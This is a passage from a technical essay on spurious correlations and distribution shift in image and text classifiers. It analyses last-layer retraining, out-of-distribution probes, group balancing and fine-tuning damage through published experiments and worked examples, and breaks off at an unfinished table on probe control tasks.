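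Suppose that a network has so far learned only the spurious feature, which matches the label in a share *p* of the examples, and has given it the best weight for that share. The margin is then ln(p/(1 − p)) on the majority and the negative of that on the exceptions. A majority example pushes with strength 1 − p and an exception with strength p. Learning the core feature would improve both kinds of example, so the average push towards it is

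p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

| Spurious feature matches the label | Average push towards the core feature |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.095 |
| 99% | 0.020 |
| 100% | falls towards 0 |

Half of the push to learn the core feature comes from the exceptions, however few they are. When the spurious feature matches the label in 99% of examples, the push is only 4% of its initial strength, but it persists until the network learns the core feature or fits the exceptions another way. At 100% there are no exceptions, so the network keeps growing more confident in the spurious feature and the push fades away.

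The difference in complexity then matters because the network has only a limited time to learn the core feature, and the backbone may learn a simpler one before the push disappears. Learning the upper digit probably also helps the network learn the lower one, because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so filters that detect pen strokes in the top half also detect them in the bottom half. Those filters are much less useful for telling a car from a truck.

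Exceptions make a network more likely to learn the core feature, but they don't guarantee it. In one version of their synthetic test, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature uninformative in 10% of examples, so it could predict the label with only 95% accuracy. The other coordinates had seven bands and predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected networks reached 98% to 100% accuracy on the training data but only 94% to 95% on the test data, about what the simple feature alone allows. They had evidently memorised most of the training exceptions instead of learning the complex features.

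The task also matters a lot. In Delzer and Bender's 2026 experiments, at the same 98% correlation, a new head could recover the brightness of the small square, but no new head did well on hair colour.

### Backbones trained without labels

If learning the core feature no longer lowers the loss, a training objective that doesn't use labels might do better. Shi and colleagues tested this on CdSprites and MNIST-CIFAR. CdSprites contains simple drawings of ovals, hearts and squares, in which colour is the spurious feature and shape is the core one. They gave every method the same altered copies of the images, with crops and flips but no colour changes, so no method had a built-in reason to discard colour.

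The table below gives the accuracies for shape when colour completely determined shape in the training data. Chance is 33.3%, and the first column is calculated from the published values in the other columns.

| Backbone | OOD accuracy, ID head | OOD accuracy, OOD head | *b* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 33.4 | 82.7 | 49.3 | 17.3 |
| Autoencoder | 33.4 | 52.5 | 19.1 | 47.5 |
| Supervised | 33.3 | 44.0 | 10.7 | 56.0 |

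Every ID head was at chance, so ordinary OOD accuracy would have rated the three kinds of backbone as equal. The OOD heads show that the self-supervised features contained most of the information about shape and the supervised features only a little. The self-supervised methods varied widely around their average, from 69.2% for SimSiam to 91.1% for BYOL.

Supervised backbones did no worse than self-supervised ones when the correlation was less than perfect. When Shi and colleagues set the correlation coefficient to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, OOD heads on both kinds of backbone classified shape perfectly. In Dominoes, the supervised features also failed only at 100% correlation.

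The autoencoders have a different problem. Their OOD heads stayed near 50% accuracy however strong the correlation was, so the correlation can't be the cause. An autoencoder has to encode enough about the shape to redraw it, but its objective doesn't require the class to be linearly decodable from that encoding. This is a fault of the features by the OOD probe's standard, though a non-linear head might still be able to extract the shape.

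### Hospitals and satellite images

On real data, the advantage of training without labels is much less clear. The next table gives Shi and colleagues' results on the original Camelyon17 and FMoW, as average accuracy for Camelyon17 and worst-region accuracy for FMoW. Each ID accuracy is the OOD-head accuracy plus *s*.

| Dataset | Backbone | ID accuracy, ID head | OOD accuracy, OOD head | *b* | *s* |
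|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Self-supervised | 91.4 | 89.8 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| | Autoencoder | 86.7 | 86.9 | 31.7 | −0.2 |
| | Supervised | 90.3 | 86.8 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| FMoW | Self-supervised | 38.7 | 29.6 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| | Autoencoder | 27.8 | 22.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| | Supervised | 73.3 | 35.6 | 6.9 | 37.7 |

On Camelyon17, the self-supervised backbones beat the supervised one by 3 points on average, with an error margin of 1 to 2 points on each figure. One of them, SimSiam, was no better than supervised training. The autoencoders had the lowest shift sensitivity, but only with heads retrained on labelled images from the new hospital. With heads trained on in-distribution data, they scored 55.2% there, against 79.4% for the supervised backbone.

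On FMoW, the supervised backbone had by far the worst shift sensitivity but also the best OOD accuracy. Its ID accuracy was 73.3%, against 38.7% for the self-supervised backbones, so it was still 6 points ahead after losing more than half of its accuracy under the shift.

Shi and colleagues conclude from the *s* values that supervised training is more sensitive to distribution shift. This is true in the sense that its ID accuracy predicts its OOD accuracy poorly, which matters when there is no shifted data to test on. But it doesn't make the unsupervised features better, because the supervised backbone classifies the shifted FMoW images more accurately with either head.

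Shi and colleagues also made versions of the two datasets in which they could control the correlation. For Camelyon17 with perfect correlation, they kept only benign patches from two of the hospitals and only tumour patches from a third. For FMoW, they gave each world region its own set of building types. These are the accuracies with OOD heads:

| Backbone | Camelyon17, correlation 0.5 | Camelyon17, correlation 1 | FMoW, correlation 0.5 | FMoW, correlation 1 |
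|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 85.7 | 80.9 | 30.0 | 26.9 |
| Autoencoder | 86.3 | 83.1 | 20.5 | 18.3 |
| Supervised | 81.5 | 73.4 | 32.3 | 25.7 |

The supervised backbone lost the most on both datasets, as it had on the synthetic ones. At perfect correlation, the self-supervised backbones led it by 7.5 points on Camelyon17 and 1.2 on FMoW. The paper's text gives these gaps as 10 and 2 points, which doesn't match its tables. The supervised figures for Camelyon17 have margins of 5 and 6 points, so even the larger gap is uncertain.

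Perfect correlation also did less damage here than on MNIST-CIFAR. The supervised features still supported 73.4% accuracy at the new hospital, where guessing would give 50%, whereas on MNIST-CIFAR they had been almost useless for classifying the photographs. The MNIST-CIFAR result therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a perfect correlation reduces accuracy on other data.

The FMoW results are another reason for caution about *s*. As the correlation rose from 0.5 to 1, the supervised backbone's OOD accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but its shift sensitivity improved from 25.1 to 12.3 because its ID accuracy fell even further, from 57.4% to 38.0%. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in ID accuracy to subsampling the data, although they also say that all the versions contain the same number of images. Whatever the cause, *s* improved even though the features were worse as measured by the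 OOD head's accuracy.

### Can self-supervised training lose a feature too?

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about contrastive learning, a family of self-supervised methods that train an encoder to distinguish pairs of similar inputs from pairs of dissimilar ones. If one feature is enough to do that, the encoder may discard others. Robinson and colleagues argue in theory that minimising the usual contrastive loss, InfoNCE, doesn't guarantee that an encoder avoids such shortcuts, and show that trained encoders can suppress features. They propose a modified procedure that makes the encoder use several features to tell inputs apart.

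Shi and colleagues reply that this earlier work didn't train its linear head on OOD data, so a biased head could have made good features look bad. That is a fair objection to accuracies measured with such a head, and their own results with ID heads on CdSprites show how misleading those accuracies can be. But it doesn't answer the theoretical argument, which is about features that the encoder discards and no head can recover.

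The two sets of results are compatible. Robinson and colleagues show that contrastive training can suppress a feature, while Shi and colleagues report datasets on which it mostly didn't. Of the three self-supervised methods Shi and colleagues tested, only SimCLR is contrastive in the sense of using dissimilar pairs. It reached 87.8% on shape in CdSprites, so the better results there include a method to which Robinson and colleagues' argument applies.

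### Damage from fine-tuning

Training can also spoil features that were good at first. The usual way to adapt a pretrained backbone to a new task is fine-tuning, which means attaching a head with random weights and training the whole network. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared this with linear probing on ID data, and with a third method that fits the head first and then fine-tunes the whole network. The averages in the table cover six ID and ten OOD test sets, and the last two columns show OOD accuracies on two of the ten.

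| Method | ID average | OOD average | DomainNet | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Fine-tuning scored higher on in-distribution data but about 7 points lower on out-of-distribution data. The gap was largest on DomainNet, where the networks were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1, which closely replicates the training data. Fitting the head before fine-tuning gave the best average on both kinds of data.

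Kumar and colleagues explain the damage with a linear network. In a small example, each input has two coordinates, and the correct output is their sum. The backbone computes one feature, *a* times the first coordinate plus *c* times the second, and the head multiplies it by *v*. Pretraining has set *a* and *c* to 1, so the feature already equals the correct output, and the right head is *v* = 1. But the second coordinate is zero in all the training data.

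Fine-tuning can't change *c*, because *c* has no effect on the training outputs. It changes *a* and *v* together until their product is 1. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the change in *v* is proportional to *a* and the change in *a* is proportional to *v*, which keeps a² − v² constant. These two conditions fix the result:

| Head at the start | Final *v* | Final *a* | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
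|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1 (fitted first) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fine-tuning from a badly chosen head can fit the training data perfectly but leave the network making errors in the direction that data doesn't cover. If the head is fitted first, fine-tuning has no training error to correct, so the features don't change. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in their linear setting, stopping early doesn't avoid the problem. In their experiments, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, compared with 67.1% for linear probing, even when they used the OOD data to choose fine-tuning's stopping point and learning rate.

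Measurements on real networks also support this. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. Fitting the head before fine-tuning reduced these distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009. The first two distances differ only slightly, so the large reduction from fitting the head first is the more convincing evidence.

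The result depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. With features from an older pretraining method, fine-tuning could do better on OOD data too.

The OOD probe may not attribute this damage to the features. In the first row of the example, refitting the head on inputs like (0, 1) gives *v* = 1 and completely repairs the output there. The probe would then attribute the whole failure to the head, although fine-tuning had distorted the backbone. The damage to the features appears only when one head must handle both kinds of input, since no single *v* is right for both. Kumar and colleagues fitted all their heads on ID data, so their accuracies don't show whether the fine-tuned features have lost information or a new head could still use them. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning the pretrained backbone raised worst-group accuracy by about 4 points, measured with a new head fitted on balanced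 data, so it didn't cause a net loss there.

### Backgrounds that predict nothing

All the failures of simplicity bias involve a spurious feature that predicts the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Feature Contamination* (2024) that features can fail under a shift even when the background is unrelated to the label.

Their theory concerns a network with one hidden layer, whose units output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. During training, many units come to respond mainly to one class. Only the examples that activate a unit change its weights. Suppose that a unit is active for 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds, and that some background property, such as brightness, has the same positive average in both classes. The waterbirds push the unit's weight on brightness up and the landbirds push it down, but nine times as many waterbirds activate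 the unit, so the weight grows even though brightness doesn't help distinguish the classes. In a purely linear network, every example would affect the weight and the two pushes would cancel.

The unit now adds brightness to the evidence for a waterbird. If the core feature contributes 1 and brightness contributes 1.2 on ID data, the sum is 2.2. If the test images are dark and brightness contributes −1.2, the sum is −0.2, and the unit outputs zero even though the bird is visible. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting the ID error becomes negligible while the OOD error stays large. Their theorem keeps the output weights fixed, so it doesn't cover a new head. If brightness contributed only −0.5, the unit would output 0.5 for a waterbird and zero for a landbird, and a new head could make up for the weaker signal. But no head could recover the signal if every unit that detects the bird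 output zero.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues took networks that perform well under distribution shift, such as CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of images paired with text. For each network, they trained a student with the same architecture and random initial weights to reproduce the original's feature vectors on ID images. They used six pretrained models and eight datasets.

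The students matched the originals on ID data but did much worse on OOD data. On the ImageNet-based test sets, the originals had higher effective robustness (as Taori and colleagues define it) than ordinary networks, and the students closed only about half of that gap. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the rest of the gap, because a student that copies the original's features should inherit the same correlations.

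However, both networks' linear heads were fitted on ID data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the features. The student closely matches the original on ID images but may encode OOD images differently. A head fitted on ID features may therefore fail on the student's OOD features even if those features still separate the classes. Fitting heads on OOD data for both networks would show how much of the gap remains. Without that test, the experiment shows that copying good features on ID data isn't enough for good OOD accuracy, but it doesn't show that the student's features lack the information needed to classify OOD images.

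Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on diverse data helps because it encodes core and background features more linearly, without removing the background. They offer preliminary evidence and leave a proof to future work. If they are right, a diversely pretrained backbone should be especially easy to repair with a new linear head, because the head could classify without relying on the background features that remain.

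## How large and how balanced must the retraining sample be?

If retraining the head works by breaking the link between background and label, a sample that contains the same link shouldn't help. In 2023 it seemed to help anyway. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, trained a network on 95% of the training data and retrained its head on the other 5%. The two parts had equally few exceptions to the spurious correlation. Both stages drew the classes equally often but ignored the groups. These are the worst-group accuracies, with the head retrained on already-used training data for comparison:

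| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network trained on all the data | 72.6 | 66.3 | 60.2 | 67.4 |
| Head then retrained on the same data | 71.0 | 66.9 | 61.9 | 67.0 |
| Head retrained on held-out data | 77.4 | 73.0 | 77.9 | 63.0 |

Results improved on three datasets, by almost 18 points on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues called this a "free lunch" because it required no extra data or labels, but they left the explanation open. The last row reports the best of four splits, which slightly inflates its results. The gain on Waterbirds is also not much larger than the baseline's standard deviation of 3.2 points over three runs.

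### Varying the balance directly

Hill and colleagues tested whether group balance was the real cause. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in each class from 0.05 to 1, separately for training the network and retraining the head. They kept the classes equal in size and the amount of data in each stage constant. They also trained the comparison networks on the held-out examples, so retraining had no advantage in total data.

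Retraining gave clear gains only when the head's sample was better balanced than the network's training data, and accuracy fell when the sample was worse balanced. A head retrained on data with a given balance had about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained on data with that balance, most strikingly on CivilComments. The pattern was the same on Waterbirds and CelebA with a small transformer in place of the ResNet-50.

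The accuracies of retrained heads and fully trained networks have an average correlation of 0.93 on Waterbirds, above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA, where one of the five values is only 0.35. Accuracies can be highly correlated without being equal, so the direct comparison at matching ratios is stronger evidence of agreement.

The earlier noisy-core example predicts this dependence. The best weight on the bird is 2 whatever the value of *r*, the ratio of minority to majority examples in the sample used to fit the head, while the best weight on the background is ln(1/*r*).

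| Minority-to-majority ratio | Weight on the background | Accuracy on the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 44.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 57.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 74.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 84.1% |

A ratio of 0.2 is enough for half of the possible gain. LaBonte and colleagues found a similar early rise in real networks. They started from a balanced sample, which for CelebA meant 92 images per group, and replaced some of the worst group's images with others of the same class. Keeping a quarter of the worst-group images left 23 blond men and 161 blond women in the CelebA sample. Averaged over the four datasets, that fraction gave 67% of the improvement over ordinary ERM.

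MultiNLI is an exception to the rule that more balance is better. Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the ratio approached 1. They cite a 2025 study by Qiao and colleagues in which the best sample for MultiNLI over-represented the majority groups. Equal groups are therefore a good default, but they don't guarantee the highest worst-group accuracy.

### Balancing the classes alone

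The original puzzle remains, since LaBonte and colleagues did see gains without better group balance. Part of the answer is in another of their experiments, which used half of each validation set to retrain the head:

| Retraining sample | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Neither classes nor groups balanced | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
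| Classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Groups balanced | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

The networks in the first row trained on balanced classes, and their training data included the held-out data. Retraining without balancing helped only on Waterbirds, where the validation set already has equal numbers of each background within each class.

Balancing the classes also changes the proportions of the groups. Only 1 in 49 men in the CelebA training set is blond. The set has 5.7 times as many non-blond as blond people, so giving the two classes equal weight multiplies the odds that a man is blond by 5.7. About 1 man in 9 is then blond. Blond men are still only 6% of the blond class, so the groups remain far from equal.

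For the best possible logistic head, this reweighting would add ln 5.7, or 1.74, to every "blond" score and change nothing else. More blond men would cross the threshold even though the weight on gender stayed the same, so a rise in worst-group accuracy after class balancing is poor evidence that the head has stopped using the spurious feature. Anyone using retraining to locate a fault should balance the classes for the ID head too. Otherwise, the difference between the ID and OOD heads will include the effect of the threshold change.

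Hill and colleagues attribute the "free lunch" mostly to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by sampling the rare class more often, which can damage worst-group accuracy when the whole network trains that way for long. On CelebA and CivilComments, retraining the head recovered the worst-group accuracy lost in the first stage. When Hill and colleagues balanced the classes in the best way for each dataset, a network trained once usually did as well as one with a retrained head. Three combinations of methods still beat every ordinary network by more than one standard deviation, and Hill and colleagues suggest that which examples were chosen may matter in those cases.

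For Waterbirds, their explanation is that the validation set is better balanced. That explains the second experiment but not the 4.8-point gain in the first, which used only data from the training set. Chance and choosing the best of four splits could together produce a gain of that size.

### Finding exceptions without group labels

Group labels are expensive, and often nobody knows the groups in advance. Two methods from 2023 try to improve the balance anyway, by looking for examples that the original network handles badly or inconsistently.

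LaBonte and colleagues proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which compares the trained network with a copy saved earlier in training. SELF picks the held-out examples on which the two networks' predictions differ most, obtains class labels for them, and adjusts the existing head on them with the classes balanced.

Disagreement is a sign of a minority example because the two networks tend to weight the same features differently. Network B from the first section gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 2. If the earlier copy has those weights exchanged, both networks score +3 on a waterbird in front of water, but on a waterbird in front of land network B scores −1 and the earlier copy scores +1. It doesn't matter which network relies more on the background. LaBonte and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear head, assuming that both networks have the same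 features and that the weights on core and spurious features add up to the same total in each network.

They selected 20, 100 or 500 examples, with the number tuned for each dataset:

| Examples selected by | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the earlier copy | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| Largest error | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| Chance | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |

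The last row is surprising because a random draw of 500 CelebA images contains about five blond men, yet the adjusted head classified 80.2% of the worst group correctly, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A change of threshold would explain why so few blond men were enough. SELF's selection clearly helped on MultiNLI but made little difference on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

Selecting the largest errors can also fail. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, the adjusted head got less than 1% of the selected examples right even after training on them. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that no head could fit these examples without different features. But the head started from its old weights and trained for only 500 steps, so longer training might have done better. Some of the examples may also have been mislabeled.

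The other method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), uses every held-out example but weights it by how badly the original network did on it. Hill and colleagues give the weight of example *i* as

ω_i = β_y·exp(−γp_i) / Σ_j β_y(j)·exp(−γp_j)

Here β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples in the class of example *i*, and p_i is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The sum in the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. With γ = 0, AFR is ordinary class balancing. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.2 gets about 20 times (e³) the weight of an example in the same class with p = 0.95. If those are typical values for the minority and the majority, a minority that makes up 5% of its class gets about half of the class's total weight.

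AFR's held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data, but its loss weights them as if they were balanced, which Hill and colleagues call implicit group balancing. The method gives extra weight to exceptions, but also to blurred or mislabelled majority images, because it can't distinguish the two.

Neither method completely removes the need for group labels, because researchers usually choose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. LaBonte and colleagues found that SELF kept much of its performance when tuned with only 1% of the usual labels, which is 6 examples on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA.

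### Weighting rare examples or discarding common ones

You can balance a sample by giving rare examples more weight or by discarding common ones. As explained earlier, weights don't affect the max-margin head when the data are linearly separable. But with enough data, the two approaches give the same result. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies the case in between, where the number of features *d* is smaller than the number of examples but not negligible by comparison.

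They consider two classes whose features follow normal distributions of equal spread, and a head fitted with the square loss, ½(1 − *y* × score)². The usual weight for the rare class is the ratio of class sizes, n₋/n₊. Their formula for the weight that gives both classes the same error on new data simplifies to

weight = (n₋ − d/2) / (n₊ − d/2)

With 800 common examples, 200 rare ones and *d* = 200 features, the best weight on the rare examples is 7, not the 800/200 = 4 that would balance the class sizes. The head fits some of the noise in its training examples, so its training errors understate its errors on new ones. The effect is equivalent to losing *d* examples in total. At the best weight, each class loses half of that, or 100 examples, which is an eighth of the common class but half of the rare one. This leaves 700 common examples and 100 rare ones, a ratio of 7.

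Solving their equations for these class sizes, with the class means four standard deviations apart, gives the following errors:

| Method | Error on the rare class | Error on the common class |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Weight of 4 (ratio of class sizes) | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Common class cut to 200 examples | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Stromberg and colleagues say the corrected weight strongly outperforms the usual one in this setting, but by these figures it equalises the two errors while barely lowering the worse one. Discarding data does much more harm, because it leaves 400 examples to fit the same 200 features.

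If the rare class has fewer than *d*/2 examples, no finite weight makes the errors equal. With *d* set to a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, the rare class would need more than 1,024 examples. These features are far from independent, so in tests on real images Stromberg and colleagues replaced *d* with the number of directions that held 99% of the variance, which was 3 for straight hair in CelebA and 2 for planes and trucks. With 20 CelebA examples, of which about 4 show straight hair, the formula then gives a weight of 5.3 instead of 3.8, and this weight clearly improved accuracy on the worse class. This count of directions is a rough guide and could miss a core feature with little variance.

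The theory covers class weights, not group weights, and it doesn't include a spurious feature. Experiments on groups give mixed results on whether it is better to discard examples or to draw the groups equally often from the whole set. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained heads on the CelebA validation set and reached 88.3% on the worst group by discarding examples, but 67.7% by drawing equally often. LaBonte and colleagues made almost the same comparison and got 88.1% by discarding and 87.0% by drawing equally often. On the other three datasets, drawing equally often did slightly better.

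Discarding examples may not explain the 20-point gap in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, because the two methods also differed in the penalty, the solver and the averaging of several heads. Still, Hill and colleagues also found that discarding worked best on CelebA, and that weighting or repeated drawing could make worst-group accuracy collapse during training. The safest course is to try both on tuning data.

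### Why the examples must be new to the backbone

In the first table of this section, retraining the head on data the network had already used changed worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points on every dataset. Balancing the groups doesn't make up for reusing data. When Kirichenko and colleagues sampled the groups equally often, a CelebA head reached 56.1% worst-group accuracy when retrained on the training set and 67.7% when retrained on the validation set. The validation set has only 182 blond men, the exceptions to the spurious correlation, compared with 1,387 in the training set, but the head did better with them because the network hadn't already used those examples.

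Both results fit the explanation given earlier, that a backbone's features for exceptions it has memorised differ from its features for new ones.

### More features than examples

On Waterbirds, DFR fits 2,048 weights to about 500 images, so many different heads match the sample perfectly. Kirichenko and colleagues limit the choice with an ℓ₁ penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss and tends to set many of them to exactly zero:

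minimise (logistic loss on the sample) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Without the penalty, DFR's worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. The sparsity may not be essential, since LaBonte and colleagues got similar results with a fixed penalty on the squared weights and a different solver.

Before fitting, Kirichenko and colleagues rescale every feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using only the retraining sample. Without this step, the penalty would favour features with large variance. The penalty strength is the only setting they tune. They try seven values, fitting on half of the validation set and choosing the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refit on the whole validation set.

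Averaging the weights from ten balanced draws also helps. On CelebA, a single head reached about 85% worst-group accuracy, the average of three reached 88.6%, and further draws added little. Averaging uses more of the majority data and cancels some of the noise in each fit, but it can't add variety to the smallest group because every draw contains the same images from that group.

The sample limits how much of the network it makes sense to retrain. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted more layers from scratch on the same balanced data, worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

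| Layers retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| Whole network | 35.6% | 77.8% |

A few hundred images can thus be enough to reweight good features but far too few to learn them.

### How many examples are enough?

The sample size needed depends on how many classes there are, how clearly the features encode them, and what has shifted. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes, using ImageNet-9, a part of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes. They fitted heads on the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using increasing numbers of images in which each object appears on a random background, up to the full 45,000. A second series added an equal number of original images. They plotted accuracy on several test sets against sample size.

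The new heads did better on random backgrounds, plain black ones and paintings, and slightly worse on the original images. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the background of a test image, the prediction stayed the same in 87.5% of cases with a head fitted to original images, and in 93.1% with a head fitted to both original images and images with random backgrounds. The gain on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R was small even with all 45,000 images. The shift there is mostly not in the background, so more examples of random backgrounds couldn't help much.

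Smaller samples can work when there are only two classes. LaBonte and colleagues' balanced CelebA sample has 368 images, and DFR's Waterbirds sample has about 530. SELF uses only 20 to 500 examples, but it starts from the old head, so it has less to learn. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, described earlier, eight images per group were often too few, although the backbone had also already been trained on those images.

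The OOD probe of Shi and colleagues trains the OOD head on 10% of the OOD test split. In the WILDS benchmark, that split has about 85,000 patches for Camelyon17 and 22,000 images for FMoW, so the head trains on about 8,500 patches or 2,200 images. FMoW has 62 categories, which leaves an average of 36 images for each, and some of the low OOD accuracy on FMoW may reflect a shortage of examples. In Camelyon17, neighbouring patches from the same slide look alike, so 8,500 patches carry less information than 8,500 independent images would. If patches from one slide appear in both the training and test parts, the OOD head's measured accuracy will also be higher than its accuracy on slides it has never trained on.

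You can check whether a sample is large enough by fitting heads to a quarter, a half and all of it. If accuracy is still rising from the half to the full sample, the head hasn't reached the best accuracy the features allow, and the linear head bias *b* is probably an underestimate.

### How precise is the measured accuracy?

The test part also needs enough examples, especially in its smallest group. If a head classifies a share *p* of *n* independent images correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy, this is 3 percentage points with 100 images, 1.5 with 400 and 1 with 900.

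CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 88.3% on that group has a standard error of 2.4 points. The difference of 0.6 points between DFR and group DRO on CelebA is therefore too small to show which is better. The error margins in most papers don't include this sampling error, because they measure the spread between training runs scored on the same test images.

Comparing two heads on the same images is more precise than testing each on a separate set. Suppose that on 180 images the OOD head corrects 20 of the ID head's mistakes and makes 8 new ones. The gain is 12 images, or 6.7 percentage points. Its standard error depends only on the images that one head gets right and the other gets wrong, and is 2.9 points. With a separate set of 180 images for each head, the standard error would be about 4 points.

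Worst-group accuracy is also biased downward, because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. If a head is 90% accurate on each of four groups and every group has 100 test images, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 87%, which makes the head look uneven when it isn't. Naming the group of interest in advance, or identifying it on the tuning data, avoids this bias.

### Building the sample

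The following steps are a reasonable starting point for a task with two classes and one known spurious feature. The numbers are rules of thumb drawn from the experiments above.

1. Set the data aside before training the backbone. Keep images from the same patient, slide or scene together, so that near-copies don't end up on both sides of a split.
2. Divide the shifted data into parts for fitting, tuning and testing. Put at least 100 images of each group in the test part, or 400 if a difference of a few points matters.
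3. Collect about 100 images per group for fitting, with every combination of label and spurious feature equally common. If exceptions are scarce, spend the labelling budget on them first.
4. If the groups are unknown, balance the classes and use disagreement between two saved versions of the network to choose which examples to label. Describe the result as class-balanced, since the groups probably aren't equal.
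5. Rescale the features with the fitting sample's own means and standard deviations. Fit the head with a penalty, choose its strength on the tuning part, and average the weights over about ten balanced draws.
6. Fit the ID head in the same way to an ID sample of the same size and with the same class balance, so that the two heads differ only in how often the spurious feature matches the label.
7. Repeat the fit with a quarter and a half of the sample, and with several trained backbones. Report the number of images in every group, the spread between runs and the standard error from the test set.

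## What can the test not show?

Suppose that an OOD head fitted to a large, balanced sample classifies 93% of the shifted images correctly. The features then represent the bird in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This result doesn't show that the original classifier was already using the bird, or that training on Waterbirds taught the network to recognise birds.

### Was the original head using the feature?

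Suppose the toy example from the first section had a third network, C, with the same two features as B but a head that gives the bird a weight of 0 and the background a weight of 1. B and C make identical predictions on all four groups, and the same new head repairs both. On a grey background, though, B still classifies every bird correctly, while C gives every bird a score of zero. The OOD probe gives the same result whether the original head underweights the bird or ignores it, because the probe starts by discarding that head.

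Both cases occur in practice. On MNIST-CIFAR, the ID heads of Shi and colleagues did not use the photograph even when the features represented it well. On Waterbirds, the grey-background test showed that the original heads did use the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues also report that the network's score for a complete picture correlated more strongly with its score for the bird alone than with its score for the background alone. Similarly, on ImageNet-9, a head fitted to ordinary photographs classified 92% of objects correctly on plain black but only 86% on random backgrounds. Testing whether a classifier uses a feature requires changing that feature in the input while keeping the classifier fixed.

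### Did this training teach the feature?

As the earlier experiments showed, most of what the probe detects on Waterbirds came from ImageNet, and even a ResNet-50 with random weights can encode colour. One control therefore fits the same head to features from the pretrained backbone before any training on the task, and a second fits it to features from an untrained backbone.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a more specific control on Dominoes. They trained a backbone on the top digit alone, so it learned only to tell 0 from 1. They then fitted a head on its features to classify the bottom half of the complete images.

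| Lower half of the image | Accuracy with a backbone trained on the top digit only |
|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% |
| Car or truck | 61.4% |

Backbones trained on the complete images did better than this on all three datasets when the correlation was 95% or 99%, so they had learned something about the lower half. When it was 100%, they did clearly better only on the digits, with 99% accuracy against 92%. On clothing, the backbone that had never trained on a coat or a dress did about as well, apparently because features for telling 0 from 1 are enough to tell a coat from a dress. High accuracy on clothing at 100% correlation is therefore no evidence that the network had learned about clothing.

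### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

A head with enough weights and enough data may also learn the task by itself, whatever the features were trained for. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for language. They trained classifiers, called probes, on the frozen features of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags.

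In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has one randomly chosen tag wherever it occurs, so "cat" might be a preposition in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
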